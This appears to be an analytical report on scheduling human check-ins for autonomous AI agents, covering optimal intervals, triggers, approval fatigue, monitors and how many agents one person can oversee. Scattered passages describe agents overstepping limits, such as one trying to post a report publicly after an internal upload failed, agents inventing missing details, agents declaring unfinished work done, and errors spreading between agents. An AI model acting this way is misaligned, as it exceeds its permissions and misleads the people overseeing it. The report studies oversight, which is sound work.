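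They then made saving ten times faster, which cut the optimal interval to less than 35 minutes. The three copies now covered so little time that the risk rose to about one in two. A team should therefore keep copies for as long as an error might go unnoticed, which can be much longer than the time since the previous check-in.

Some agents can go back to an earlier state by themselves. In *AgentRewind*, Zhuang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 82 long engineering jobs and let it return to any earlier point with notes on what had gone wrong. The success rate was 62.2% when the agent couldn't go back, and 87.8% when it could and the software restored both the files and the agent's record of the conversation. The rate was only 43.9% when the software restored the conversation but not the files.

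In one job, a smaller model repaired an image library, then overwrote six test files by running a program in the wrong mode. Rolling back to the point just before the overwrite recovered the files and kept the repairs. Restarting from scratch lost the repairs each time, and none of the 26 restarts finished the job.

Going back cut the share of failed jobs by about two-thirds. If it cut λ by as much in ordinary work, the 98-minute interval would grow to about 170 minutes. That estimate is optimistic because a program in the experiment checked each attempt and reported the first requirement the agent had not met. In ordinary work, the agent or a person would often have to find the fault first.

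The software restored only files in the agent's workspace and could not undo network requests or changes to outside services. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that keep memory and other state over long periods, found that few systems can reverse the effects of a bad record, and fewer still can undo an outside effect such as a payment. Saved states are therefore a reason to lengthen the interval that minimises cost, but not to lengthen the limit for serious harm from outside actions.

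### Whether the interval should change during a run

With a constant failure rate and reliable check-ins, the interval should stay the same throughout a run, because after each clean check-in the agent is as likely to fail as it was at the start. If the failure rate rises, the frequency of check-ins should rise in proportion to the square root of the rate, so an agent whose failure rate quadruples needs check-ins twice as often. This rule comes from the method in Keller's *Optimum Checking Schedules for Systems Subject to Random Failure* (1974).

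In an example from Nakagawa's chapter, the failure rate starts at zero and rises steadily. In the best schedule, the first check comes after 206 units of time, and the next three follow at intervals of 102, 85 and 75.

If jobs differ in difficulty, a clean check-in, where the human finds no error, can justify a longer interval. Suppose half of an agent's jobs produce an error every 2 hours on average and half every 32 hours, and nobody knows which kind a job is. With c at 10 minutes and w at 1, the first interval should be about 67 minutes. A clean check-in makes it more likely that the job is easy, so the next interval can be 76 minutes, and about 90 after a second clean check-in. If the human finds an error at the first check-in, the job is probably hard, and the next interval should be 51 minutes.

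If a check-in can miss a problem, the wait before the next one should be shorter than the wait before the first, because the agent may already be off course. Kaio and Osaki give an example with a constant failure rate and inspections that miss one failure in ten. In the best schedule, the first inspection comes after 15.1 units of time, and each later one comes 13.4 units after the previous inspection.

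*Cadence* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested fixed and changing intervals between checks, with a model as the checker. The coding agent worked on 300 programming tasks, 155 of which it had failed without checks. It solved 23.9% of those 155 with a check every 3 steps, compared with 14.2% with a check every 15 steps. On the tasks it had already solved without checks, it succeeded at least 88% of the time at every interval tested.

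They then built a checker that waits longer after each check that finds no serious fault, up to a maximum, and returns to the shortest interval after a serious one. With it, the agent solved 76 more of the 300 tasks than without checks. The checker also gave advice and could reject a step before the agent took it, so the gain doesn't come from timing alone. Running it often took few resources, whereas a person needs a fixed amount of effort to switch attention for every check.

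A team that knows which steps are risky can schedule check-ins closer together around them before any fault occurs. Zhou and colleagues simulated a 16-step job in which four consecutive steps had a 75% success rate and the others had 90% or 95%. Their model placed checks closer together around those four steps.

### How much a wrong failure rate matters

The best interval varies inversely with the square root of λ, so a fourfold error in estimating the failure rate only doubles or halves it. If the true rate is one failure per 480 minutes but the team believes it is one per 1,920, it will check every 196 minutes instead of every 98, and its total cost will be 25% higher than at the best interval. If the team believes the rate is one per 120 minutes, it will check every 49 minutes, and its total cost will also be 25% higher.

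A rough estimate of λ is therefore good enough to start with. The failure rate estimated from the forum log was between 0.4% and 3.4% per minute. If the team plans for 1.2%, which is about three times the lowest estimate and a third of the highest, the formula puts the cost at most about 15% above the minimum for any rate in that range. Keller also derived a schedule to limit the worst possible result when the probability of failure is unknown.

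If damage speeds up, an interval that is too short is safer than one that is too long. When damage grows as kt², doubling the best interval raises the total cost by 67%, while halving it raises the total cost by 42%.

The limit for serious harm is much more sensitive to estimation errors, because an error in h changes the limit by the same factor. A team that underestimates h by a factor of four will allow runs four times too long and accept four times the intended risk in each one. The team can reasonably use the middle of the plausible range for λ, but it should use the top of the range for h.

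## What should trigger a check-in

A check-in can start after a set time, at every action, at any risky action, at a milestone such as a finished plan, when monitoring software raises an alert, when the agent asks a question, or when the job ends. In the "like" button job, a half-hour timer would never go off, because the agent finishes in 24 minutes. Requiring approval for any email to members would stop the agent at minute 20, and reviewing its plan might reveal the faulty click counter before the agent writes it.

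### When people check now

Anthropic's February 2026 study is the most detailed account of how closely people supervise agents. It draws on records from Claude Code and from the company's public API, which other companies use to build their own agents. The Claude Code records cover whole sessions, so Anthropic could time each turn from when the agent started until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. The API records cover more kinds of work but show only single tool calls. A Claude model classified the records because privacy limits kept the researchers from reading them.

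The median turn stayed at about 45 seconds, but the longest turns grew. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in 1,000 exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes to over 45, then fell somewhat. The rise did not come in jumps when new models came out, so users' growing trust and more ambitious tasks probably contributed.

As users gained experience, full automatic approval rose from about 20% to over 40% of sessions, and interruptions rose from 5% to 9% of turns. The study counted interruptions but not the errors users let pass, so it cannot show how well this style of supervision works.

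In the API records, people seemed to be involved in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper limits, because the model sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Anthropic could not tell real use from tests or see whether its customers reviewed the work later. The Claude Code figures are almost entirely about software.

Later data on Claude Code show a similar pattern. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected sessions from open-source developers who had agreed to publish them. Jellyfish Research's *AI Agent Autonomy* uses records from companies that buy Jellyfish's software.

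| Data | Median turn | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, to January 2026 | 45 seconds | Over 45 minutes |
| Baumann and colleagues, to September 2026 | 20 seconds | 55 minutes |
| Jellyfish Research, spring 2026 | 1 minute | 94 minutes |

Jellyfish's method cannot record durations under a minute, and the long turns it records include time spent waiting for other software. In 83% of the longest turns, people were active for at most 30% of the time.

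*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median OpenAI employee had 2.5 hours of agent turns on one day in June. Because this is a daily total, it does not show how long any agent ran between check-ins.

Companies that build agents for other people to use often set much tighter limits. In *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025) found that 68% of deployed agents take at most about ten steps before a person steps in. Of the 60 teams that answered, 47% reported fewer than five. Teams said they set such limits on purpose, partly because agents' plans are unpredictable. The survey ended in October 2025 and relied heavily on the researchers' own networks, so it is a better guide to why teams limit their agents than to how many do so now.

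### Every action, or only risky ones

A person who approves every action can stop any mistake before it happens. But the "like" button job could require 70 approvals, which at ten seconds each would take nearly 12 minutes, more than the operator now spends on the whole job.

Requiring approval for every action causes approval fatigue and also leads people to turn the requests off. A company with this policy may therefore end up reviewing very few actions. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, almost half of the active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some commands run without approval. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

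Asking only about risky actions interrupts people much less often. At the 0.8% rate of irreversible actions in Anthropic's API records, 70-step jobs would produce about one request for every two jobs. Deciding which actions are risky is the hard part. A list of permitted tools is simple, but it doesn't distinguish between uses of the same command, which can send code to a company's private storage or make it public.

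Repeated blocks are a sensible trigger for a check-in because an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions has probably misunderstood its job or run out of permitted ways to do it. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model judges each action in context. In one case inside Anthropic, the second model blocked an agent from putting a report on a public code-sharing site after it failed to upload the report to an internal drive. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

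Anthropic also compared sessions that its safety software had flagged. According to a model's grading, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting records from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so some of the difference may come from who uses each one.

When a safety company tested the second model with artificial attacks, the model still missed 7% of them after Anthropic had strengthened it. Willison agrees that using the second model is better than constant approval requests, but worries more about malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads than about accidents.

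Checking individual actions is also a weak way to find faulty work such as the click counter, because saving a file looks harmless.

### Plans and other milestones

A plan is often the best place to catch that kind of fault. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, found that people make roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of those about how to do it. Reviewing a plan focuses people on the decisions they already tend to make.

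The first plan is the most important one for a human to check. Johnston and colleagues found that the first request in a conversation with Codex was more than twice as likely as the fourth to involve work that would take a person over an hour. Later requests tended to be refinements.

A developer can review a plan quickly, before the agent has built anything. If the plan for the "like" button is to add one to a counter at each click, the developer may notice that nothing records who clicked. But the plan may be too vague to reveal the fault, or the agent may depart from it. Few plans, for example, would mention testing the email code on the live member list.

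Check-ins at later milestones, such as just before new code goes live, can catch some of these departures. But someone has to choose the milestones in advance, and the agent may sit idle until a person arrives. If the agent decides when it has reached a milestone, it can also trigger a check-in too early by declaring unfinished work complete.

### Clocks and budgets

Check-ins at fixed intervals can catch errors that give no sign of trouble, but they happen regardless of what the agent is doing. Jellyfish Research describes an agent that ran for over three hours because it was waiting for an automated build and test process. With a check-in every 30 minutes, a person would have been called six times to look at an idle agent.

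A budget of steps or money would not have run out during that wait. It also adjusts to the agent's speed, since a faster model reaches its limit sooner. But an agent waiting for a reply that will never come may use none of its budget, and then only a time limit would trigger a check-in. It makes sense to set both limits and check in when either is reached, though neither can prevent an irreversible action before then.

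The right budget also depends on who gives the instructions. In Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions, each prompt set off about ten actions on average and sometimes over 100. Prompts from experts in the task set off about 12 actions, compared with about five for novices. A limit of ten actions would therefore often interrupt experts, who need the check least, and rarely interrupt novices.

### Alerts

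Monitoring software can check every step and alert a person only when something looks wrong. This takes little of the person's time if the alerts are accurate, but accuracy is hard to achieve when dangerous steps are rare. Suppose one step in 1,000 is dangerous, and the software flags 90% of dangerous steps and 0.4% of harmless ones. In 1,000 steps, it would raise about one true alarm and four false ones. People who find that most alarms are false may stop investigating them properly.

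*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, favours fixed checkpoints in stable conditions and human intervention as problems arise in uncertain ones. It reports no experiment in the framework. A weakness of this advice is that monitoring software has to recognise a problem before it can raise an alert, which is hardest in unfamiliar conditions. OpenAI took 11 days to discover what its agents were doing in July 2026, and for most of that time no alert brought anyone to look. Alerts are safer when combined with scheduled check-ins, so that someone still checks when no alert is raised.

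### When the agent asks for help

If an agent asked for help whenever it needed it, most other triggers would be unnecessary. Anthropic's February study is somewhat encouraging, since Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Among the developers Baumann and colleagues studied, however, users interrupted in 4.5% of turns, while Claude Code asked in about 3%. The two studies cover different users and may count questions differently. Neither shows whether the agent asked at the right moments.

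Experiments can test this by removing information the agent needs. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and put three to five gaps in each, such as a missing value or conflicting instructions. Agents could ask a simulated person, who answered only questions about those gaps.

| Model | Gaps missed, database tasks | Needless questions, database tasks | Gaps missed, software tasks | Needless questions, software tasks |
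|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 45% | 77% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 | 77% | 46% | 73% | 48% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 41% | 64% | 64% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39% | 46% | 65% | 74% |

Every model missed more than a third of the gaps, and nearly half or more of the questions they asked were needless. The models could solve 67% to 91% of the tasks when they had all the information, but at most 39% when they had to ask for it. Some of the "needless" questions may have been reasonable ones that the test didn't cover.

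Asking every question at the start would not solve the problem, because most gaps in the database tasks became visible only once the agent had looked at the data. Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps while it worked, but 11% when it could see only the written request. Agents may also become less likely to ask as a conversation goes on. *AgentAbstain* (2026) cites an earlier test in which ten models asked too little and got worse in longer conversations. In another test, agents tended to invent missing details instead of asking for them.

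Newer models still ask many needless questions. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra asked a question in 23% of information-finding tasks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 12%, while the other models did so in 5% or fewer. Of the 609 questions from all the models, 53% were about something the user had already said, 23% had nothing to do with what the user wanted, and 24% were about something the user had left out.

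Agents seem especially poor at asking about limits on what they may do. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 48 tasks, with the goal, the background information or the limits vague or missing. When the goal was unclear, completion fell by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask. When the limits were unclear, completion fell by only 2 points, but the share of runs that stayed within those limits fell by 73 points. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would have let them finish much of the incomplete work but would have prevented few of the violations.

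An agent cannot follow a limit nobody has told it about, so the 73 points do not measure bad behaviour alone. They matter for check-ins because if a person forgets to say "don't test on live members", the agent will probably finish the job without asking. Enforcing such a limit in the software is safer than waiting for the agent to ask about it.

Instructions can make agents ask more. In *PersonaCUABench*, agents asked in 78% of the action tasks where the user wanted to review first and 16% of those where the user told them to act. In the first group, they mostly asked to confirm what they were about to do. Training helps too. Trinh and colleagues trained a smaller model to find more gaps and ask fewer needless questions. *CLEAT* (2026) describes a trained agent that asked for clarification on 86% of vague instructions and correctly decided whether to ask in 84% of cases. Those instructions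 were vague from the start, which is an easier test than noticing a gap halfway through a job.

When an agent asks a question, it should say what it has found so that the person can see which answers are possible. Otherwise, even a good question can get an answer the agent can't use. In one *PersonaCUABench* task, the agent asked which year the user meant. The simulated users all named 2025 or 2026, but the website only had data for 2024, so every run failed.

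A missing fact is worth interrupting someone for only if it would change the best plan. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) calculated which missing facts met this standard in 43 planning tasks, such as assigning nurses. Getting those facts was a major bottleneck for the agents.

An agent's question is thus a useful reason to check in, but its silence is very weak evidence that all is well.

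### The end of the job

A review at the end takes the least planning and lets the person judge the whole result. Most correction now happens at that point. Baumann and colleagues found that users objected to or corrected the agent's work after about 46% of prompts, roughly ten times as often as they interrupted it.

Those corrections miss some problems. When the agent had written more than 99% of the code, users objected about as often as in other sessions, but the finished code contained 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines, compared with 0.15 when people and agents wrote it together. An automated scanner counted the weaknesses, and the projects may have differed in other ways.

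Sometimes nobody reviews the work. Amplifying (2026), a market-research site, found a human reviewer on 45.5% of 268 agent-written code changes that projects had accepted. The share varied sharply between agents. The person who started the agent may have read the code without leaving a record, so the true share could be higher.

A final review also comes too late to prevent irreversible actions, and some mistakes can't be detected yet at that point. Pan and colleagues describe AI agents in insurance whose errors are discovered only later, through financial losses or delays in approving patients' treatment. Work like that needs a second review once the consequences are known.

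### Whether the law should fix the trigger

Anthropic argues in its February study that it is too early to require particular forms of oversight. It says that requiring people to approve every action would slow work down without necessarily making it safer, and that regulators should instead ask whether people are able to monitor the agent and intervene. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this position because it sells agents that are worth more when they run longer. But the evidence on how people handle approval requests supports its narrower claim about requiring approval for every action.

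Others want firmer limits. In a 2025 paper that Anthropic cites, Mitchell and others argue that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because the risk grows with autonomy. Tomašev and colleagues want stricter controls on irreversible tasks, such as making a financial trade or emailing an outsider. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed already require human approval at critical steps, especially for agents that deal with the public.

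The case for requiring approval of irreversible actions is much stronger than the case for requiring approval of everything. When the harm takes one step, a person monitoring the agent can't react in time to stop it. An outsider can also check whether a rule about specific actions was followed more easily than whether someone was monitoring properly. Even Anthropic recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Approval will still fail sometimes, so where possible it is better not to give the agent the power to act. Pan and colleagues describe one agent that can only read a company's live systems and write bug reports, leaving engineers to make the changes.

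Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is closer to Anthropic's approach. It requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively while the systems are in use. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, watch for faults, stay alert to trusting it too much, override its output and stop it. The oversight measures must suit the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting.

The article does not set an interval between check-ins, and it generally does not require a person to approve each action. The exception is identifying people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, where in most cases two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Hourly check-ins would not be enough to comply if the person checking had no way to understand or stop the system.

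Whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use. An agent that screens job applicants would normally be high-risk, but not one that adds a button to a forum. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

### Matching actions to triggers

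In 2025, Feng, McDonald and Zhang proposed five levels of agent independence, each named for the role left to the person: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The levels are useful for describing a product, but a single level is too coarse for setting check-ins. In the "like" button job, the developer can safely be an observer while the agent reads code but should be an approver when it sends email.

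The table below therefore matches triggers to kinds of action. These pairings are judgements based on the evidence above, and no experiment has compared all seven triggers on the same work.

| Kind of action | Example on the forum | Main trigger | Backup |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading that changes nothing | Reading the forum's code | End of the job | Alert if the agent opens private data |
| Reversible edits to a private copy | Writing the click counter | Review of the plan, then a clock or step budget | Tests and review at the end |
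| Reversible changes to a live system | Putting the button on the site | Approval before release | Alert if errors rise, with a saved copy ready |
| Actions that a person can only partly undo | Ordering an email service with a cancellation fee | Approval above a spending limit | Regular review of spending |
| Rare irreversible actions | Emailing all 3,000 members | Approval each time, or no access to the tool | A second model that can block the action |
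| Frequent replies to outsiders | Answering members' support questions | Approval of unusual or costly replies | Regular review of a random sample |
| Choices that depend on what the person wants | Deciding whether members may like their own posts | The agent's question | Review of the plan |
| Waiting for something to happen | Waiting for a long test to finish | A clock set to the expected wait | Alert when the event occurs |

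## How many agents one person can oversee

Most of these triggers require a person's attention, so someone running several agents may have to handle more than one check-in at once. An agent that needs approval for an email may have to wait while the person reads another agent's code. If the work needs careful reading, one person can probably oversee about three or four agents at once, and fewer if an agent could do serious harm within minutes. A remote assistant for driverless cars covers far more machines, but those cars can usually stop safely when they need help.

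### What review does to fan-out

The basic estimate is the fan-out formula, NT/IT + 1, where NT is an agent's neglect time and IT is its interaction time. If NT is 30 minutes and IT is 6 minutes, most of which the operator spends reading and testing the agent's work, the formula gives 30/6 + 1, or 6 agents.

Letting agents run longer may barely raise the number one person can oversee, because longer runs usually leave more to read. In the earlier invented example, a check-in took 8 minutes after a 15-minute run and 24 minutes after an hour-long one. That gives a fan-out of 2.9 for the short runs and 3.5 for the long ones. If check-in time kept growing at the same rate, fan-out would not pass 3.8 however long the agents ran.

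*ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements showing that coding agents produce about 34 to 47 tokens per second, a token being roughly three-quarters of a word. An average adult reads about five tokens per second, so a person who read every word could not keep up with even one agent writing continuously. The 6 minutes in the example partly reflects a decision about how much to leave unread, and a team can always raise its nominal fan-out by checking less.

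### Agents waiting in line

The formula also leaves out the time agents spend waiting for the operator, which grows with every agent added. Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a standard model for calculating this time. In the model, one repairer looks after several machines that break down at random.

Here the agents are the machines. Runs average 30 minutes and check-ins average 6 minutes. Both follow an exponential distribution, so the chance that a run or check-in ends in the next minute doesn't depend on how long it has already lasted. The operator handles one agent at a time, and an agent that needs attention stops until the operator gets to it.

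The calculation gives a weight to each number of agents that could need the operator at once. The weight for none is 1. Each further weight is the previous one times the number of agents still running, times IT/NT, which is 0.2. With four agents:

- None needs the operator: 1
- One does: 1 × 4 × 0.2 = 0.8
- Two do: 0.8 × 3 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Three do: 0.48 × 2 × 0.2 = 0.192
- All four do: 0.192 × 1 × 0.2 = 0.038

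The weights add up to 2.51. The operator is free only when no agent needs attention, which is 1/2.51 of the time, or 40%. The other 60% is 36 minutes in each hour, enough for six check-ins, so each of the four agents gets one about every 40 minutes. Each agent runs for 30 of those minutes and has the operator's attention for 6, so it waits for the remaining 4.

| Agents | Operator busy | Average wait per check-in | Agents working at any time |
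|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 1 minute | 1.6 |
| 3 | 47% | 2.3 minutes | 2.4 |
| 4 | 60% | 3.9 minutes | 3.0 |
| 5 | 72% | 6 minutes | 3.6 |
| 6 | 81% | 8.5 minutes | 4.0 |
| 8 | 93% | 15.6 minutes | 4.6 |

With six agents, only four are working on average, though the simple formula implies five. Even with a hundred agents, only five would be working on average, because the operator can finish at most ten check-ins an hour and each one allows 30 minutes of work. Going from four agents to six adds one working agent but more than doubles the time agents wait for the operator. Four is also the most agents an operator can oversee while staying under the 70% limit from the robot studies.

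More regular check-ins would shorten these waits. If every check-in took exactly 6 minutes, agents would queue less often behind an unusually long one.

### The safety limit

The queueing model suits agents that stop when they need help. An agent with an error it has not noticed keeps going, so the operator has to visit it on schedule whether or not it asks. If the operator takes turns among N agents, each one runs unattended while the operator checks all the others, which takes (N − 1) × IT. That time must not exceed the safe interval, so:

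N ≤ 1 + safe interval / IT

If each check-in takes 6 minutes, one person can oversee six agents when the safe interval is 30 minutes and three when it is 12 minutes. After 300 hours without serious harm, the cautious limit calculated earlier was an interval of 6 minutes, which allows two agents. A safe interval of an hour would allow 11, but the queue then sets a lower limit. A team should use the smaller of the safety limit and the queue limit.

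Even this limit is too high when check-ins vary in length. If their lengths follow the same exponential distribution as before, an operator who takes turns among six agents will take more than 30 minutes to return to a given agent in 44% of rounds. To return within 30 minutes at least 95% of the time, the operator could oversee only three agents.

Software can enforce the interval by pausing any agent whose time has run out. If the operator is late, the team gets less work done, but no agent keeps running past its limit. The pause has to come at a safe point, though. An agent that has taken a forum offline to update it should bring it back before stopping.

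Running more agents also raises the total risk, whatever the check-in schedule. If each agent has the one in 1,000 hourly chance of causing instant serious harm used earlier, the chance of such harm over eight hours is about 0.8% with one agent and about 4.7% with six. More frequent check-ins would not lower either figure, because the harm is instant.

### Switching costs and shared failures

A team that measures interaction time (IT) with one agent will underestimate it for six, because switching between agents adds time to every check-in. One developer told Long and colleagues that after concentrating on one session, they could not remember or even find what they had asked another session to do. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, most developers said agents had reduced their workload, but many still found supervising them mentally demanding.

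If switching adds 2 minutes to each check-in, interaction time (IT) rises from 6 minutes to 8 and fan-out falls from 6 to 4.75. In the queueing model, each of four agents would then wait about 7 minutes for a check-in, and the operator would be busy 71% of the time. This is above the 70% limit, so one operator could oversee only three agents.

The model also assumes that agents run into trouble independently. Suppose six agents are adding features to the same forum when somebody changes the test database, and every agent's tests fail at once. If the operator deals with them one by one, the last agent waits 30 minutes and the average wait is 15. But a single repair may restart all six if the operator realises that the failures have one cause.

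A shared fault is worse when it doesn't cause any of the agents to stop. If the instructions for all six agents wrongly allow members to see each other's email addresses, all six will build features that reveal the addresses. Comparing the agents' work won't expose the mistake, because they all made it. Agents that read each other's notes can also pass errors on, as they did in the July 2026 incident.

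Agents can also interfere with each other even when none of them makes a mistake. Of the 16 developers in Long and colleagues' experiment, 14 had already seen agents make overlapping or conflicting edits. In separate interviews, one developer said that reconciling overlapping work had taken longer than doing the jobs in sequence would have. Most of those interviewed split the work so that agents never touched the same code, the kind of independence the formulas assume.

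### What people manage in practice

Long and colleagues interviewed 14 developers, most of whom ran two to four agent sessions at a time, with three the most common number. All worked at the same research organisation and had plenty of practice. They usually started a second agent to fill the time they would have spent waiting for the first. All 14 said that coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. They most often missed errors and requests for clarification, the signals that most need a quick response.

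Long and colleagues ran one of the few controlled experiments on people using several coding agents. The 16 participants each had 20 minutes to complete six small programming jobs with their ordinary tools, and another 20 minutes for six similar jobs with a planning tool and a dashboard that showed which agents needed attention.

| Measure | Ordinary tools | With the dashboard |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once, on average | 2.3 | 3.3 |
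| Jobs completed, out of six | 4.2 | 5.7 |
| Noticed when agents finished or needed help (rating out of 7) | 3.6 | 6.2 |
| Felt in control (rating out of 7) | 3.9 | 4.3 |

Jobs completed per minute rose by 63%. Participants also reported feeling more in control and redirecting the agents better, but both gains were too small to distinguish from chance. The dashboard seems to have cut the time that agents spent waiting for someone to notice them, and this waiting counts as a loss in the queueing model. But participants did not have to review or merge the code, and in ordinary work review takes up most of the check-in. We can therefore infer little from this result about how many agents a person can oversee when someone has to vouch for the code. No published experiment appears to have randomly assigned people different numbers of agents and counted the errors they missed.

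OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. That is about 25 hours of agent time per eight-hour day, which could mean three agents running during office hours or one running around the clock. OpenAI also says a growing number of its researchers run four or more agents at once. This figure is each researcher's daily peak and includes sub-agents, which an agent starts by itself, so a researcher could reach four after starting only one. Over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours involved at least one human intervention.

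*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence of what happens when agents produce more than people can check. The study followed 802 developers at a software company that had told its engineers to double their output using AI. By April 2026, the company was producing 3.1 times as many code changes as in early 2025 but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so the load on each reviewer doubled.

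| Share of code changes | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by software | 19% | 84% |

The typical reviewer commented on about three changes a month throughout, while approvals without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have had a fixed amount of attention and handled the extra changes by checking most of them less carefully, although a reviewer can also read a change carefully and approve it without comment.

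The share of changes that the company later reversed did not rise, and bug fixes were no more likely to follow soon after a change, which is some reassurance that quality did not collapse. He and colleagues caution that these measures miss undiscovered defects, incidents, and code that has become harder to maintain. The company was also unusually keen on AI and had many new projects, where AI raised output most.

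Surveys point to a similar number of tools as the interviews do. *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* (Bedard, Kropp and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 1,488 US workers. People who used up to three AI tools reported higher productivity, but productivity fell among those who used four or more (Rogelberg, 2026, *'AI brain fry' is real*). Work that required close oversight of AI was associated with 14% more mental effort and 12% more fatigue. Among AI users, 14% said they had experienced this kind of exhaustion, and that group also reported 39% more major errors (The Decoder, *Study warns of "AI Brain Fry" as workers hit cognitive limits*).

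The survey is weak support for a limit of three agents because it counted tools, and someone can run five agents inside one tool. It also relied on self-reports and can't show that the tools caused the fatigue, since people with demanding jobs may use more tools. The study comes from Boston Consulting Group, which sells advice on adopting AI. Still, it suggests that people may not be able to manage as many agents for a whole working day as they can for 20 minutes.

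### Driverless cars and groups of robots

Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) says that about 70 remote assistants are on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 driverless cars, or about one for every 43 cars. The assistants neither drive the cars nor watch them continuously. A car's software sends them a question when its confidence is low, and it can reject the answer. Reuters' *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) adds that some staff could prompt a stopped car to move out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour, which Waymo says has happened only in training.

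*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, says that all seven driverless-vehicle companies it questioned refused to disclose how often their cars request human help. Waymo's other figures set an upper limit on the time its remote assistants can spend on each ride. Seventy assistants on duty around the clock provide 11,760 hours of attention a week, and the cars give over 400,000 rides in that time. Even if the assistants were never idle, they could spend less than two minutes on the average ride.

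What happens when nobody answers matters at least as much as the ratio of agents to overseers. Interiano (2026) says in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre in that case, such as pulling off the freeway. A slow answer then delays the truck, just as it delays a paused agent. Aurora gave no ratio of assistants to trucks.

Regulators have sometimes required far more remote operators. According to Human Progress' *As of February 17, 2026, Waymo has approximately 70 remote assistance agents*, China long required about one for every three vehicles and has since loosened the rule. The requirement came partly from concern about taxi drivers' jobs, so the ratio reflected policy as well as what the cars could do.

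| Machines | Machines per person | What they handle alone |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo's cars | About 43 | All the driving, including deciding when to ask for help |
| Chinese driverless taxis, under the older rule | About 3 | The driving, with a remote safety operator |
| The most autonomous robot groups cited by Whetten and colleagues | 12 to 16 | Much of the control, navigation and use of equipment |
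| Bomb-finding robots in Whetten and colleagues' simulation | 3.5 in use, out of 6 | Driving to a chosen point, but not the search |

The last two rows come from *Beyond Robot Fan-Out*, by Whetten, Goodrich and Guo, which also cites robots that need two or three operators each. In their simulation, the bomb-finding robots could only signal how close a bomb was, so people usually steered them by hand for the last stretch. Having six robots available made little difference to someone who could keep only three or four in use.

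In a harder version of that job, which added eight mine-clearing robots, people working in pairs each controlled over a third fewer robots than people working alone. They also answered 42% more of a simulated commander's questions. Whetten and colleagues conclude that a lower fan-out need not mean worse performance. Their evidence on the main task is thin, because each person in a pair also found fewer mines. The researchers attribute this to the easy mines running out. But the extra answers suggest that people with fewer robots had attention to spare, which an operator needs when several things go wrong at once.

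*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) warns that greater autonomy can let one person supervise more robots while leaving that person less time to intervene.

Waymo's assistants also work as a pool, and an AI team could do the same. In the queueing model, agents wait an average of 5.9 minutes when two operators share 12 of them, compared with 8.5 minutes when each operator has six of their own. But a person who picks up an unfamiliar agent needs longer to understand it. If sharing adds one minute to each check-in, the average wait rises to 8.9 minutes, slightly longer than without sharing. Pooling suits short, self-contained questions, such as whether a refund is within policy, better than it suits reviewing a day's programming.

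The ratio of 43 is a poor target for language-model agents because it depends on a machine that recognises when it needs help. In the earlier tests of missing information, every coding agent failed to ask about more than a third of the gaps. The help a person gives can also be wrong. Senator Markey's office describes a Waymo car that relied on incorrect information from a remote assistant and passed a school bus with its stop sign out. A person who answers dozens of agents in quick succession and knows little about each job could easily make a similar mistake.

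### Putting an agent in charge of the others

A supervising agent reads the worker agents' output, answers their simple questions and passes on to the person whatever seems to need a human. Some coding agents already start and direct their own helpers. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026) tested three that do: Codex, Claude Code and Kimi Code.

A supervising agent can greatly reduce the time a person spends on review. Suppose one run in ten contains an error, and a person who reviews a run catches half the errors. At 6 minutes each, the person can review ten runs an hour. If a supervising agent sends the person 80% of the faulty runs and, by mistake, 25% of the sound ones, the person sees only about three runs in ten, so the same hour covers 33 runs. By the fan-out formula, the number of workers one person can oversee rises from 6 to about 17.

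| Per hour of the person's time | Person alone | With a supervising agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs covered | 10 | 33 |
| Runs with an error | 1 | 3.3 |
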